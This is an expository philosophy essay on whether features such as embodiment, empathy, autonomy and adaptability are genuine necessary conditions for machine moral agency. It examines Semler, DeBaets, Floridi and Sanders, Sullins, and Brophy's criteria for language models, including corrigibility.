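# Whether superficial features can be necessary conditions for machine moral agency

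## What the question asks and how to test a proposed condition

A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, can bear responsibility for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. For several decades, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have argued about whether a machine could also be a moral agent. Many have published conflicting lists of what such a machine would have to do, which include interacting with its surroundings, learning, having a body, showing empathy and conversing competently about ethics. Critics make the more basic objection that many of these features are superficial, in that human moral agents have them but nobody has shown that every moral agent must.

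Judging that complaint requires knowing what "moral agent" means and how someone could establish that moral agents must have a given feature.

### Agents, patients and responsibility

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, begins with a case in which someone or something called Tommy destroys Marvin's house. If Tommy is a strong gust of wind, Marvin has had bad luck and nobody is to blame. If Tommy is a giraffe, it did at least do something, but it would be odd to accuse it of wrongdoing. If Tommy is an adult human, we can also ask whether he acted wrongly, whether he had an excuse and whether he owes Marvin compensation. The damage is the same in each case, and only the kind of thing that caused it differs. Tommy could also be an AI system, say one that steers a demolition machine and has picked the wrong address. If the system resembles the wind in the relevant way, any wrong lies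 with the people who built it, sold it or sent it out, or else with no one. If it resembles the person, some of the wrong may be its own.

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts rather than merely behaving as the wind does. Philosophers disagree about where acting begins. On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Looser accounts count bacteria and simple learning programs as agents. Semler uses the stricter account for moral agency, because she finds it implausible to call an action wrong if it was not caused by anything the agent believed, wanted or intended. This makes a mind of some kind (not necessarily a conscious one) a requirement before any other conditions are proposed.

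Acting is still not enough to make something a moral agent. A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but nobody thinks it has broken a moral rule. Causing harm is not enough either. A patch of ice can injure a pedestrian who slips on it, but the ice has done nothing wrong. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", a description that fits neither the lion nor the ice.

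A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or to which they owe consideration for its own sake. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas hold that the most basic duties to a patient are to benefit it and not to harm it. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Most writers assume that every moral agent is also a patient, but Semler finds no obvious reason to rule out an agent that nobody could wrong. If sentience makes something a patient, and moral agency requires sentience, then all moral agents are patients. But the claim that moral agency requires sentience needs an argument, and requiring patienthood at the outset would assume that claim. Whether a machine is a moral agent is therefore a separate question from whether it is a moral patient.

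Moral responsibility here mainly means accountability, so others can fairly blame or praise a responsible person. The traditional conditions are that the person had control over the action and knew what they were doing, including its moral significance. A person can do wrong without being accountable for it. In one of Semler's cases, somebody coerces a man into stealing his coworker's dog. Taking the dog was wrong, but it seems reasonable not to blame him. She thinks that some beings are permanently in a similar position. Lennie, in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to. He knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong, but his cognitive impairment means that he is not accountable for it. Semler calls beings like Lennie deontic moral agents ("deontic" means concerning right, wrong and duty). She distinguishes them from responsible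 moral agents, who can do wrong and are accountable for it.

One might object that Lennie is responsible, but only to a small degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas a being either is or isn't capable of acting wrongly. The distinction between accountability and wrongdoing matters even to a reader who is unsure about Lennie, because accountability may require features that wrongdoing does not, and lists of conditions for "moral agency" often leave unclear which of the two is meant.

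In practice, the term is used even more loosely. Semler finds eight meanings: a moral agent may be an entity that people expect to meet moral standards, or one that has moral obligations, is accountable, is open to praise and blame, has moral worth, acts competently in moral matters, is autonomous, or is answerable to others. Individual authors also switch between these meanings. Gary Watson, a philosopher of responsibility, defines moral agents as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters, and then describes them as autonomous and accountable. His definition leaves open whether autonomy is part of what moral agency is or just something that helps a person act competently. Autonomy is a condition in the strict sense on only one of these readings.

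Somebody who judges everything by results may wonder why it matters whether a machine counts as a moral agent, if it reliably brings about good outcomes. Semler answers with an imaginary oracle that has a strong record of right decisions and no discernible method. Even a strict utilitarian might hesitate to rely on it, since a good record gives limited assurance about the next decision unless the oracle can at least pick out what is morally relevant. This example shows only that reliability needs some basis, which might fall well short of moral agency. The classification also matters in the case of the wrecked house, because Marvin wants to know whether anybody wronged him, and he can't settle that by tallying outcomes.

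### How the debate came to machines

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, credits Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with prompting the first thinking about how to build machines that behave ethically, although Asimov used the laws mainly to generate conflict in his science fiction and engineers have found them hard to apply. Among academics, according to Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, the topic seems to have begun mostly as an interesting area in which to apply philosophical theories and a forum for computer scientists and engineers to think about philosophy. It became a practical concern over the following two decades, as increasingly autonomous systems came into use in transport, healthcare, finance, law and the military.

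As Behdadi and Munthe formulate it, the question that came to dominate the debate is which conditions, if any, are necessary and which are sufficient for a machine to count as a moral agent. Defenders of the standard view require rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, while functionalists require only the right behaviour and reactions.

James Moor, a philosopher, gave the field an influential classification in 2006. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

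- Ethical impact agents are things whose operation has good or bad effects on people. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, as does a cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft comes too close to the ground.
- Explicit ethical agents process ethical information and work out what to do in a range of situations, rather as a chess program works out a move.
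- Full ethical agents have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) as well. Adult human beings belong here.

Moor thought that engineers should try to build explicit ethical agents rather than full ones. His labels can mislead readers, since all four contain the word "agent". Semler argues that watches, alarms and decision programs, as Moor describes them, are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states that action requires. On her account, they are just increasingly sophisticated systems, and no amount of moral behaviour alone will make one a moral agent. A functionalist would disagree about the decision programs, though probably not about the watch. Either way, Moor's scheme is more useful for guiding engineers than for determining who can do wrong.

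### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence

A feature is a necessary condition of moral agency if nothing could be a moral agent without it. It is a sufficient condition if anything that had it would be a moral agent. Write *M* for "is a moral agent", *F* for "has the feature" and □ for "in every possible case", and the two claims are:

- Necessity: □∀x(Mx → Fx)
- Sufficiency: □∀x(Fx → Mx)

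Evidence is weaker than a necessary or sufficient condition. A feature is evidence of moral agency if finding the feature in something raises the probability that it is a moral agent, and the size of the increase varies from case to case.

Apologising is evidence of moral agency, since most of those who apologise are moral agents, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A proud man who never apologises can still wrong his neighbours, and a recorded announcement can contain an apology for a late train without being a moral agent. Keeping moral rules has a similar status. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him, and who would refuse if that brought him more playtime. His conduct matches the rule but is rather weak evidence that he understands morality. Behdadi and Munthe describe the dispute between functionalists and defenders of the standard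 view in similar terms. Functionalists regard the behaviour as enough for moral agency, while defenders of the standard view regard it as "mere indicators" of the capacities they care about.

A claim of necessity covers every possible case, so a single possible moral agent without the feature refutes it. In symbols, the claim's negation is ◇∃x(Mx ∧ ¬Fx), where ◇ means "possibly", M means "is a moral agent" and F means "has the feature". A survey of actual moral agents, however large, cannot establish necessity. Every moral agent anyone has ever met was born on Earth or close to it, but nobody thinks a child born on Mars would grow up exempt from morality. Such a survey would also include billions of people but only one species, with one evolutionary history, so features that merely occur together in that species will look inseparable.

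Semler warns that it is easy to mistake capacities that are sufficient for moral agency in humans for capacities that moral agency requires in general. She names self-consciousness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) as features that people should not treat as necessary without further argument.

There may also be more than one way to be a moral agent. Philosophers call a capacity multiply realisable if different mechanisms can produce it. If one mechanism does a job in humans and a different mechanism could do the same job in something else, then neither mechanism is necessary, although having one or the other may be. A list of necessary conditions should therefore include what the human mechanism does rather than the mechanism itself.

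### The charge of superficiality

The charge against many published lists is that an author looks at familiar moral agents, finds that they have a certain feature, and lists it as a condition without giving any reason why moral agency needs it. The feature may be one of appearance, conduct, build or origin. It can matter enormously in human life and still be superficial as a condition of moral agency. An unsupported condition may yet turn out to be correct, so the charge does not imply that the condition is false.

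Semler's plainest example is having two eyes, a condition nobody has proposed. Eyes have nothing to do with the capacity to be a moral agent, and some human moral agents don't have two. Requiring moral agents to be human is no better without an argument, since it rules out every other candidate in advance. Nye and Yoldas make a similar complaint about moral patients. They call it "indefensibly arbitrary" to grant that an entity can suffer harm in the same morally important sense as a human being, but deny any duty not to harm it merely because it lacks certain intellectual abilities or biological features.

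Actual lists of conditions are harder to fault, because they usually come with reasons. DeBaets names four requirements for a machine to be a moral agent: physical embodiment, adaptive learning, empathy, and a teleology toward the good, by which she means that its makers must design it to be moral and it must want to be moral. She argues for empathy on the grounds that a moral agent has to recognise when it has met another being with needs, grasp what might harm that being, and tell a toddler from a magazine rack before rushing in to help. These are good reasons to require that an agent detect other beings' needs and give them weight, and her own example is a machine that does this with sensors for body language, stress and tone of voice. Further argument is needed to show that the agent must also feel something on another's behalf, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by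 empathy.

DeBaets does take a step in that direction, arguing by analogy that emotion is inherent to human rationality and that machine morality needs it in the same way. She is inferring from familiar agents, with very little further argument. The fault often takes this form in published work. The author gives a reason that supports something weaker than the listed feature, then uses the human case to fill the gap.

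### Four questions for any proposed condition

The following questions are working tests drawn from different authors' arguments, though no author in this literature presents them as a set. Each proposed condition should be checked against all of them.

1. Is there a possible moral agent without the feature?
2. What about moral agency requires the feature?
3. Would the same rule exclude people whom everybody counts as moral agents?
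4. Is the condition so loose that a thermostat passes?

Actual people make the best counterexamples. DeBaets argues against the idea that a moral agent needs a sense of God because many people are atheists or agnostics and are still moral agents. Corporations are a more doubtful case. Semler notes that several philosophers consider corporations moral agents without having to think that corporations are conscious. But a corporation has conscious members, and some would say that it is not an agent over and above them.

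Imagined beings are even riskier test cases. Semler invents an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people, but whose inner workings scientists cannot understand. Intuitions differ on whether TJ's standing would change if its brain turned out to consist of gummy worms, or if a magician had conjured it up, and she thinks intuition might reasonably fail in a case like this. Also, someone who believes that a feature is necessary will say that any imagined agent without it only looks like a moral agent. An imagined counterexample therefore counts as evidence only if both sides can agree, on grounds that do not involve the disputed feature, that the being could do wrong.

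An adequate reason for a proposed condition has to start from something that moral agency is and arrive at the feature. Semler's case for requiring moral concepts has this form. Moral agents are beings that others hold to moral standards, and it would be unfair to hold a being to standards that it had no means of making sense of, so a moral agent needs some concepts such as wrongness. No argument of this kind supports requiring two eyes. Semler's argument can still be disputed, because perhaps unfairness is an objection to blaming the being and has no bearing on whether it did wrong. An author therefore has to say which idea of moral agency they mean, since a reason that works for accountability may fail for wrongdoing.

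Asking whether a proposed condition would exclude people guards against setting a standard for machines that humans do not meet. DeBaets, for example, rejects some people's view that a moral agent must be completely free, because circumstances, past actions and limited abilities constrain all freedom, including that of humans. A rule requiring complete freedom would therefore leave no moral agents at all. Excluding people whose moral agency is disputed, such as young children and psychopaths, proves little against a condition. A fair condition also concerns the capacities an agent has, whether or not it is using them at the moment, since a sleeping surgeon is not weighing moral considerations but is still a moral agent.

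The thermostat example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Nye and Yoldas recount, one can describe an ordinary thermostat as wanting the room to be no warmer than the set point and acting on its beliefs about the temperature. An author who counts this as having beliefs and desires, and requires nothing else for moral agency, must count the thermostat as a moral agent. Nye and Yoldas follow Dennett in using a stricter standard, on which talk of beliefs and goals must be an indispensable part of the best explanation of behaviour. People meet this standard and thermostats do not, because a person's beliefs and goals each combine with many others to produce a wide variety of behaviour.

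A condition can be necessary for moral agency even if a thermostat satisfies it. Moral agents have to exist in time, for example, and thermostats do too. Such a condition does not help distinguish moral agents from thermostats, so the rest of the list has to. If the thermostat satisfies the whole list, the list is not sufficient for moral agency. In practice, the last two tests can conflict, because an author who tightens a condition to exclude the thermostat may also exclude some people.

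### The reply from stipulation

The best reply to the charge is that critics are asking for the wrong kind of support, because people may define a term for a purpose. DeBaets does so openly. She calls an action or agent "moral" if it has a non-accidental orientation toward the good, and she defines an "agent" as a locus of decision-making and action. She sets institutions aside because her purpose is to discuss discrete entities. She wants criteria that ethicists and engineers can both use. An engineer designing a care robot needs to know what to build and cannot wait for philosophers to agree on the nature of moral agency. Every list of conditions, including the critics' lists, also has to start from human examples, because there are no other agreed examples. Semler likewise accepts that any plausible conception of moral agency has to include ordinary adults.

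Much of this is right, but a condition that holds by stipulation holds only for people who adopt the stipulation. If a laboratory defines an "artificial moral agent" as a robot with a body, a learning program and sensors for distress, then a program without a body doesn't meet the definition, but this doesn't show whether the program could wrong Marvin. Semler calls approaches of this kind separatist, because they treat artificial moral agency as distinct from moral agency. Her leading example is Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who want to build systems that behave as if they were moral agents. She worries that using the same term for both kinds of agency can lead people to misunderstand one another, credit machines with a standing they lack, and misjudge what the machines can do. If everyone stipulates a definition, the question of whether a given machine is a moral agent has no answer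 independent of the definition chosen.

A definition made for a purpose can also be criticized, because one can ask whether the purpose requires the feature. If the purpose is to decide which robots may work unsupervised on a hospital ward, a condition belongs in the definition only if it affects how the people on the ward fare. Whoever proposes the condition therefore still has to give a reason for it, by explaining what that effect is.

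Stipulation also covers less of an actual list of conditions than one might expect. DeBaets stipulates the meanings of two words, but she argues for her four requirements. She writes that artificial moral agents need some form of embodiment "like all moral agents", which is a claim about every moral agent and so is open to counterexamples. A teleology toward the good more or less follows from her definition of "moral", but empathy does not. Whether one can pursue the good without empathy presumably depends on what the good is, and she leaves that largely open.

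Human beings are a reasonable starting point. Chemists learned what gold is by examining samples, and they now say that nothing without 79 protons in its nucleus is gold, however yellow and heavy it may be. They treat the number of protons as essential because it explains how gold behaves. Every sample also came from the same solar system, but chemists ignore that because it doesn't explain gold's behavior. Human examples can likewise supply candidate features for moral agency, and they show that the whole set of human capacities is enough for it. They do not show which of those capacities moral agency needs, whether features that occur together in humans (moral agency and moral emotions, for instance) could occur apart, or whether all moral agents must be of one type. A list drawn from human examples is therefore a set of hypotheses, and its author cannot use it to rule out a machine as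 a moral agent until someone has explained why moral agency requires the listed features.

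## The view that observable behaviour is enough

Functionalists avoid reading too much into human examples by listing only conditions for moral agency that an observer can record, which leaves out consciousness, free will and inner understanding. Floridi and Sanders (2004) gave functionalism its best-known form in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which programs, animals and organisations can all be sources of good and evil whether or not they have mental states.

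Part of their motivation was practical. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders write that moral thinkers have traditionally sorted evils into two kinds. Moral evils, such as war and torture, come from human agency, and natural evils, such as floods and disease, do not. Harm that an autonomous program causes on a computer network fits neither category well. Perhaps nobody chose it, but it would be odd to call it a natural disaster. It can also be hard to trace to one programmer, because teams build software from components that other people wrote, and the program may change with use. If only humans can be moral agents, some of this harm seems to have no moral agent behind it.

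### Levels of abstraction

A mechanic describes a car by its engine and bodywork, while an insurer describes it by its running costs and market value. Both descriptions can be correct, although each leaves out most of what the other includes. Floridi and Sanders call the set of features that a description can mention its "level of abstraction". Higher levels include fewer features.

Floridi (2013) sets the theory out at length in *The Ethics of Information*. He holds that we must choose a level of abstraction before we can say whether something is an agent. He compares this with Alan Turing's treatment of machine intelligence. Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do in it, rather than trying to define intelligence.

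At the most abstract level Floridi considers, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its environment. Alice, an ordinary adult, and an earthquake are both agents at that level. Floridi concludes that the level leaves out too much and adds three features. To state them, suppose a system is in some state *s* and follows a rule *R* that determines which states can come next.

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other. An input can move the system out of *s*, and the system can send an output back.
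- Autonomy: the system can move out of *s* without any input.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change *R* itself, so that the same state and the same input later lead to something different.

Floridi illustrates the combinations with things that someone watches through a video camera for thirty seconds. (A juggernaut is a huge processional cart.)

| What the camera shows | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
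|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox or mill | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alice is an agent at this level. The solar system's entry is puzzling, because if adaptability means that a system's interactions change its rule, something with no interactions should not be adaptable. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) finds Floridi and Sanders' examples "particularly problematic" and suggests that the relationships between the three criteria need strengthening.

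### The matchbox machine

The difference between changing state and changing the rule is easiest to see in Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses and consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face on its turn. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. To move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random, so the probability of a move is the proportion of beads in the box that are its colour.

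After the game, the operator adjusts every box that Menace used. Suppose the box for the empty board started with two beads for each of the three openings (corner, edge and centre), which gives each a probability of 1/3, and Menace opened in the centre. If it lost, the operator removes one centre bead, and the probability of opening in the centre falls to 1/5. If it drew, the operator adds one centre bead, and the probability rises to 3/7. If it won, the operator adds three, and the probability rises to 5/9. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

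Somebody who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves, but can't see its play change. At this level, Floridi says, Menace is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it is not an agent. Somebody who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level Menace is also adaptable, and it is an agent. Somebody who opens the boxes finds that Menace has always followed the same rule, which is to draw a bead at random from the box that matches the board. Only the numbers of beads have changed, and they are part of the machine's state, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and is not an agent.

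Floridi thinks the same is true of machine learning in general. A user who cannot see the code sees a program that changes how it works, while someone who reads the code sees a program following fixed rules. Companies rarely let users read the code of modern software, so he considers the level of abstraction that hides the code the appropriate one, and at that level an email filter that learns is an agent.

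### From agents to moral agents

Floridi holds that any agent capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. He imagines watching two carers, H and W, on a hospital ward. Both record the patient's condition, make flexible decisions about her surroundings, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but an observer cannot tell which is which by watching them. Floridi challenges anyone who calls the human a moral agent to explain why the machine is not one.

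Whether the agent is good or evil depends on a threshold. Let *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ be the values of the features that the level includes, and let *f* be a function that combines them into one number. The agent is good if

*f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *τ*

at all times, where *τ* is an agreed tolerance. For a thermostat that looks after hospital patients, *f* could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being they should have. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages that the filter sorts wrongly. In Floridi and Sanders' original statement, a single action over the threshold makes an agent evil, which would condemn nearly everybody if the tolerance were at all strict. Floridi adds that thresholds for humans are only partly quantifiable and usually rest on some kind of consensus.

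People set the tolerance using their own ethical judgement. A filter that loses 3% of messages is good if they set it at 5% and evil if they set it at 2%. The threshold is a reasonable way to grade performance, but it does nothing to show that the thing being graded is a moral agent, since an umbrella could be graded in the same way by how much rain it lets through.

### Being a source of evil without being to blame

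Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, such as a phone app. But he distinguishes identifying the source of an evil from deciding whether that source deserves blame. He calls the source "accountable" and the blameworthy party "responsible", although accountability more often means being open to blame. He thinks people who confuse the two wrongly assume that all moral assessment is about assigning responsibility.

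Floridi supports the distinction with several cases. Parents tell small children that they have done something wrong before the children are old enough to be responsible. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, although to them it is a game. Oedipus tries not to kill his father and doesn't mean to marry his mother. He is not responsible for either evil, but he is still the source of both. The distinction doesn't excuse designers, whom Floridi compares to the parents of a man in his thirties who turns out to be a serial killer. People may blame the parents bitterly, but the parents will not go to prison for the murders. The machine's owners can re-engineer it without punishing it, just as people build higher banks along a river that floods.

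The distinction is sound, and Semler's account of Lennie relies on a similar one. But Lennie knows, to some extent, that he has done wrong, whereas a rescue dog presumably doesn't know that it has done right. Oedipus is an ordinary adult with an excuse, so his case shows only that someone capable of responsibility can escape it on a particular occasion. Children are still becoming responsible, and correcting them helps them do so. The argument therefore rests mostly on the dogs, but a lost walker can be grateful to the dog that found her without thinking that it would have wronged her by losing the scent.

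A river can cause harm, but nobody calls it a moral agent. Floridi can answer that a river does not meet his three criteria. A lion does meet them, however, and it can also cause harm. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals can therefore be moral agents without displaying free will, emotions or mental states. A reader who is sure that the lion has wronged nobody could treat this as a refutation, but it is more charitable to conclude that Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" to mean any self-directing source of good or bad effects, which is different from a being that can do wrong.

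Brey (2014) calls the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and he argues that describing artefacts this way is a sound alternative to attributing moral agency to them. This alternative keeps much of what is useful about treating machines as moral agents. For example, a hospital could still investigate, repair or withdraw a machine that harmed a patient. The practical case for extending moral agency to machines is therefore weaker than it first looks.

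### Who chooses the level, and why that one?

If a machine's status as a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction, it matters a great deal who chooses the level. Lucas argues that there are no natural levels, and that the one at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise morality. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a machine with its designer's view. According to this paper, if a table that the machine cannot modify controls everything it does, the designer's view shows a difference between the machine and a human being. The paper holds that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

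Floridi has two answers. The first is that people always choose a level for a reason, which they have to justify, so the choice is not arbitrary. The second, about the designer's view, is that if an agent stopped being a moral agent as soon as someone could explain its behaviour at the level of its construction, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents, not even humans.

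The second answer is a good reply to anyone who thinks a visible mechanism is enough to disqualify a machine. But it also counts against Floridi's own treatment of Menace, which loses its agency when somebody opens the boxes. A complete map of Alice's brain might also show fixed rules operating on changing states. Floridi could say that Alice is an agent at one level and not at another. However, if Alice lies to her sister, publishing the map should not change whether Alice wronged her. Similarly, a company should not be able to end its program's moral agency by publishing the code.

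He says the right level must be one at which Alice counts as a moral agent, but many levels satisfy that requirement, including one that adds an understanding of right and wrong to the three criteria. He prefers the level with only the three criteria, mainly because an observer cannot be sure of another being's mental states, and he calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition" of moral agency. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still regard humans as moral agents even if they were zombies with no mental states.

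Neither consideration shows that mental states are unnecessary. A feature can be essential even when nobody can check for it. Having 79 protons was essential to gold for thousands of years before anyone could count them. Consequentialism is a theory about which actions are right, and it leaves open what counts as an action, so a consequentialist can regret the damage a storm does without calling the storm a moral agent.

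Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that Floridi's criteria blur the difference between acting and merely behaving. Their example is software that makes hiring decisions or medical diagnoses. Its decisions can have serious moral consequences, but this does not show that it understands justice or harm. They conclude that a machine can play a moral role without being a moral agent in the strict sense. Floridi would agree that the software may understand nothing, so the example counts against him only if moral agency requires understanding, which has to be argued separately.

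Floridi gives a similar reply to the objection that machines are not free. He says machines could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. This assumes that machines choose. A pendulum is autonomous in Floridi's sense because it changes state without any input, so this kind of autonomy does not establish that anything made a choice.

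### Paralysis and memory loss

Floridi calls his three criteria an "effective characterization" of agents, not a definition, so he might not require every possible agent to meet them. But he also says that moral agents are any interactive, autonomous and adaptable systems that can do good or evil. Readers who treat these as necessary conditions can test them with human cases.

An illness could leave a woman unable to move any muscle, including those of her eyes, but still able to hear her family talking and think about what they say. Nothing she did would reach them. The 2004 wording defines interactivity as responding to a stimulus by changing state, so she would have it, because the conversation changes her thoughts. She would not have it under the 2013 wording, which requires that the agent and its environment be able to act on each other. A camera would show no interaction, whichever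 wording is used.

Suppose a woman can think but cannot move or communicate. Surgeons give her an implant that turns her brain activity into speech, and she promptly uses it to tell a malicious lie about her brother. It would be strange to say that the implant made her a moral agent. She seems to have been one already, and the implant let her speak. Floridi could reply that until then she was only a potential source of evil, which is true if a moral agent must be able to affect the world. The case is therefore good evidence that outward interaction is not part of what makes someone capable of wrongdoing, but it will not persuade people who define a moral agent as a source of effects.

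He could also choose a lower level that includes her brain activity, where she would be visibly interactive. But the more of her brain's workings the level includes, the more her learning may look like a fixed rule operating on a changing state, as Menace's did, and she may then not count as adaptable.

Memory loss makes a stronger counterexample. A man who cannot form new memories that last more than a few minutes might find a wallet, read the owner's address, realise that he ought to return it and keep the money. He would have done wrong, and someone can agree with this without taking a view on whether moral agents must learn. Real patients with severe memory loss often retain some ability to learn new skills, so they might technically satisfy adaptability. But even if this man had lost that ability too, he would still have wronged the owner.

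A defender might say that he did adapt, because reading the address changed what he was inclined to do. This is a change of state if we describe him in detail, and a change of rule if we describe him more coarsely. If it counts as adaptability, the criterion requires only that an agent respond to new information, not that it learn anything lasting. That weaker requirement is more plausible, and it also matters for machines, because a language model whose parameters are fixed after training can still respond differently to what it reads during a conversation.

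Autonomy has a similar problem. Imagine someone who is unconscious except when a visitor speaks to him, and who lies to every visitor. He never begins anything without a stimulus, but he wrongs the people he deceives.

Floridi adopts the three criteria because they rule out earthquakes and give an agent some independence from its surroundings and makers. This is a reason to require some feature of that kind, but it does not show that moral agency requires these three. The criteria are also rather easy to meet. An ordinary thermostat fails the autonomy criterion, but Floridi says a more advanced hospital thermostat would be an agent if it had autonomy and could regulate its own criteria for operation, and he refers readers to a 2011 newspaper review of a learning thermostat. Such a device would be a moral agent, because it affects patients' well-being and so can do good or evil. He even counts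 a paint that detects dangerous vibrations in a structure as an agent at one level, and the paint's warnings could presumably save lives.

### Apparent intentions and responsibilities

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets a higher standard. He holds that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent, and that it is one if the answer to three questions is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction.

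The first is whether the robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users. He means this in the engineer's sense that no other agent directly controls it, which excludes remotely operated machines such as the Predator drone. Bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in this sense too, so he does not consider autonomy sufficient. The second is whether the robot's behaviour is so complex that people can make sense of it only by assuming that the robot intends to do good or harm. The third is whether they can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

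Sullins's main example is a robot nurse. He holds that it is a moral agent if it works without direct control, appears to act deliberately, and behaves in a way that people can explain only by ascribing to it a belief that it has a duty to care for its patients. The belief can be "merely apparent", and the robot need not be conscious. This claim is stronger than the as-if approach, which recommends only that people treat such a machine as if it had the underlying capacities. Sullins thought nobody had yet built such a nurse, although he said the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

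Sullins defends the low standard for autonomy against Selmer Bringsjord, who denies that robots can ever be moral agents. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which stood for doing right, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. PERI's program determines what it does, and adding a random element would only make its behaviour random. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so Bringsjord's standard might exclude humans too. Sullins is fairly applying the test that a condition should not exclude people whom everybody counts as moral agents, but his reply only removes one reason for excluding PERI and gives no reason to include it.

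The requirement that people be *forced* to ascribe an intention is the main reason thermostats don't qualify, because anyone can explain a thermostat without ascribing one. But the requirement also creates a problem for Sullins. If the nurse's behaviour makes sense only if we assume it believes it has a duty, we have good reason to think it really has that belief. If the belief is merely apparent, something else explains the behaviour, and anyone who knew what that was would not be forced to ascribe a belief. An engineer may be able to explain the nurse's behaviour in terms of its program while a patient cannot. Whether the nurse qualifies then depends on how much the observer knows, as it did with Menace.

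Sullins treats answering yes to all three questions as sufficient for robot moral agency, but he also writes that such agency "requires" behaviour that shows an understanding of responsibility. This requirement would exclude the paralysed woman, who exhibits no behaviour. It might also exclude a man who cheats everyone he meets and never acts as if he owed anybody anything. Sullins could answer that the cheat hides his cheating, which shows that he knows what others expect of him. But another cheat might be too powerful to bother hiding it, and he would wrong people just as much.

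There are better reasons for the requirements than Floridi's. If an operator controls the robot, the act is the operator's. If the robot has no intention, the harm looks like an accident. If it has no grasp of responsibility, it resembles the lion. However, these are reasons for requiring control, intention and some moral understanding. They justify requiring the corresponding behaviour only because it is evidence that the robot has those capacities, so it is not clear why appearing to have them should be enough.

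### Ten criteria for language models

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) considers observable behaviour for a different purpose, which is to determine when people can responsibly use large language models where decisions matter morally. He assumes that these systems are not moral agents and describes them as simulating moral agency.

He argues that five older criteria for artificial moral agents no longer suit the technology: transparency, explainability, predictability, ethical consistency and accountability. Earlier writers often had in mind programs that followed explicit rules, which engineers could read. A language model's output depends on billions of parameters and varies from one run to the next, and its explanation of an answer may not describe how it produced the answer. In place of the older criteria he proposes ten:

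1. Moral concordance: its behaviour consistently fits widely accepted moral principles and stays within the range of defensible human responses.
2. Context sensitivity: it notices the morally relevant details of a situation and adjusts to them.
3. Normative integrity: it keeps to a coherent set of values and resists biases in its training data.
4. Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge.
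5. Systemic resilience: it keeps behaving well under attack, stress or unexpected input.
6. Trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies people in relying on it.
7. Corrigibility: people can reliably correct, update or retrain it.
8. Partial transparency: it gives useful insight into its decisions even if its inner workings remain opaque.
9. Functional autonomy: it can carry out morally significant tasks without constant supervision.
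10. Moral imagination: it finds sound responses to new dilemmas, considers marginalised perspectives and can criticise flawed norms.

Brophy applies these criteria to an imaginary driverless bus controlled by a language model. When a wheelchair user boards on a snowy day, no fixed rule can set how long the bus should wait. Context sensitivity lets the bus judge this, and functional autonomy lets it lower the ramp without asking anyone. When two passengers start shoving each other, it has to tell a playful push between friends from a menacing one between strangers. Moral imagination might help it recognise that a wife is at risk from an abusive husband even where local custom tolerates his conduct. If it sees what looks like a theft or a drug deal, normative integrity should keep it from racial profiling.

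In the fourth scenario, the brakes fail and the bus must hit either five jaywalking students or a woman with an infant. Moral concordance concerns whether the bus's choice fits human principles such as minimising harm, and partial transparency means it can later report which factors mattered. In the last scenario, an attacker tries to take over the bus with a prompt injection, an instruction inserted into the text the model processes. Systemic resilience helps the bus resist, and corrigibility lets engineers retrain it if it fails. Brophy also gave these scenarios to ChatGPT-4o and found its answers impressive, although writing about a brake failure is much easier than handling one.

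He is right that the older criteria make poor conditions of moral agency, but a better reason than opacity is that they would exclude many human moral agents too. Nobody can work out a person's decisions by examining her brain, and people are often unpredictable and inconsistent. When deciding what to put on the road, though, a model's inability to meet a criterion does not show that the criterion is unnecessary, since the model may simply not be ready.

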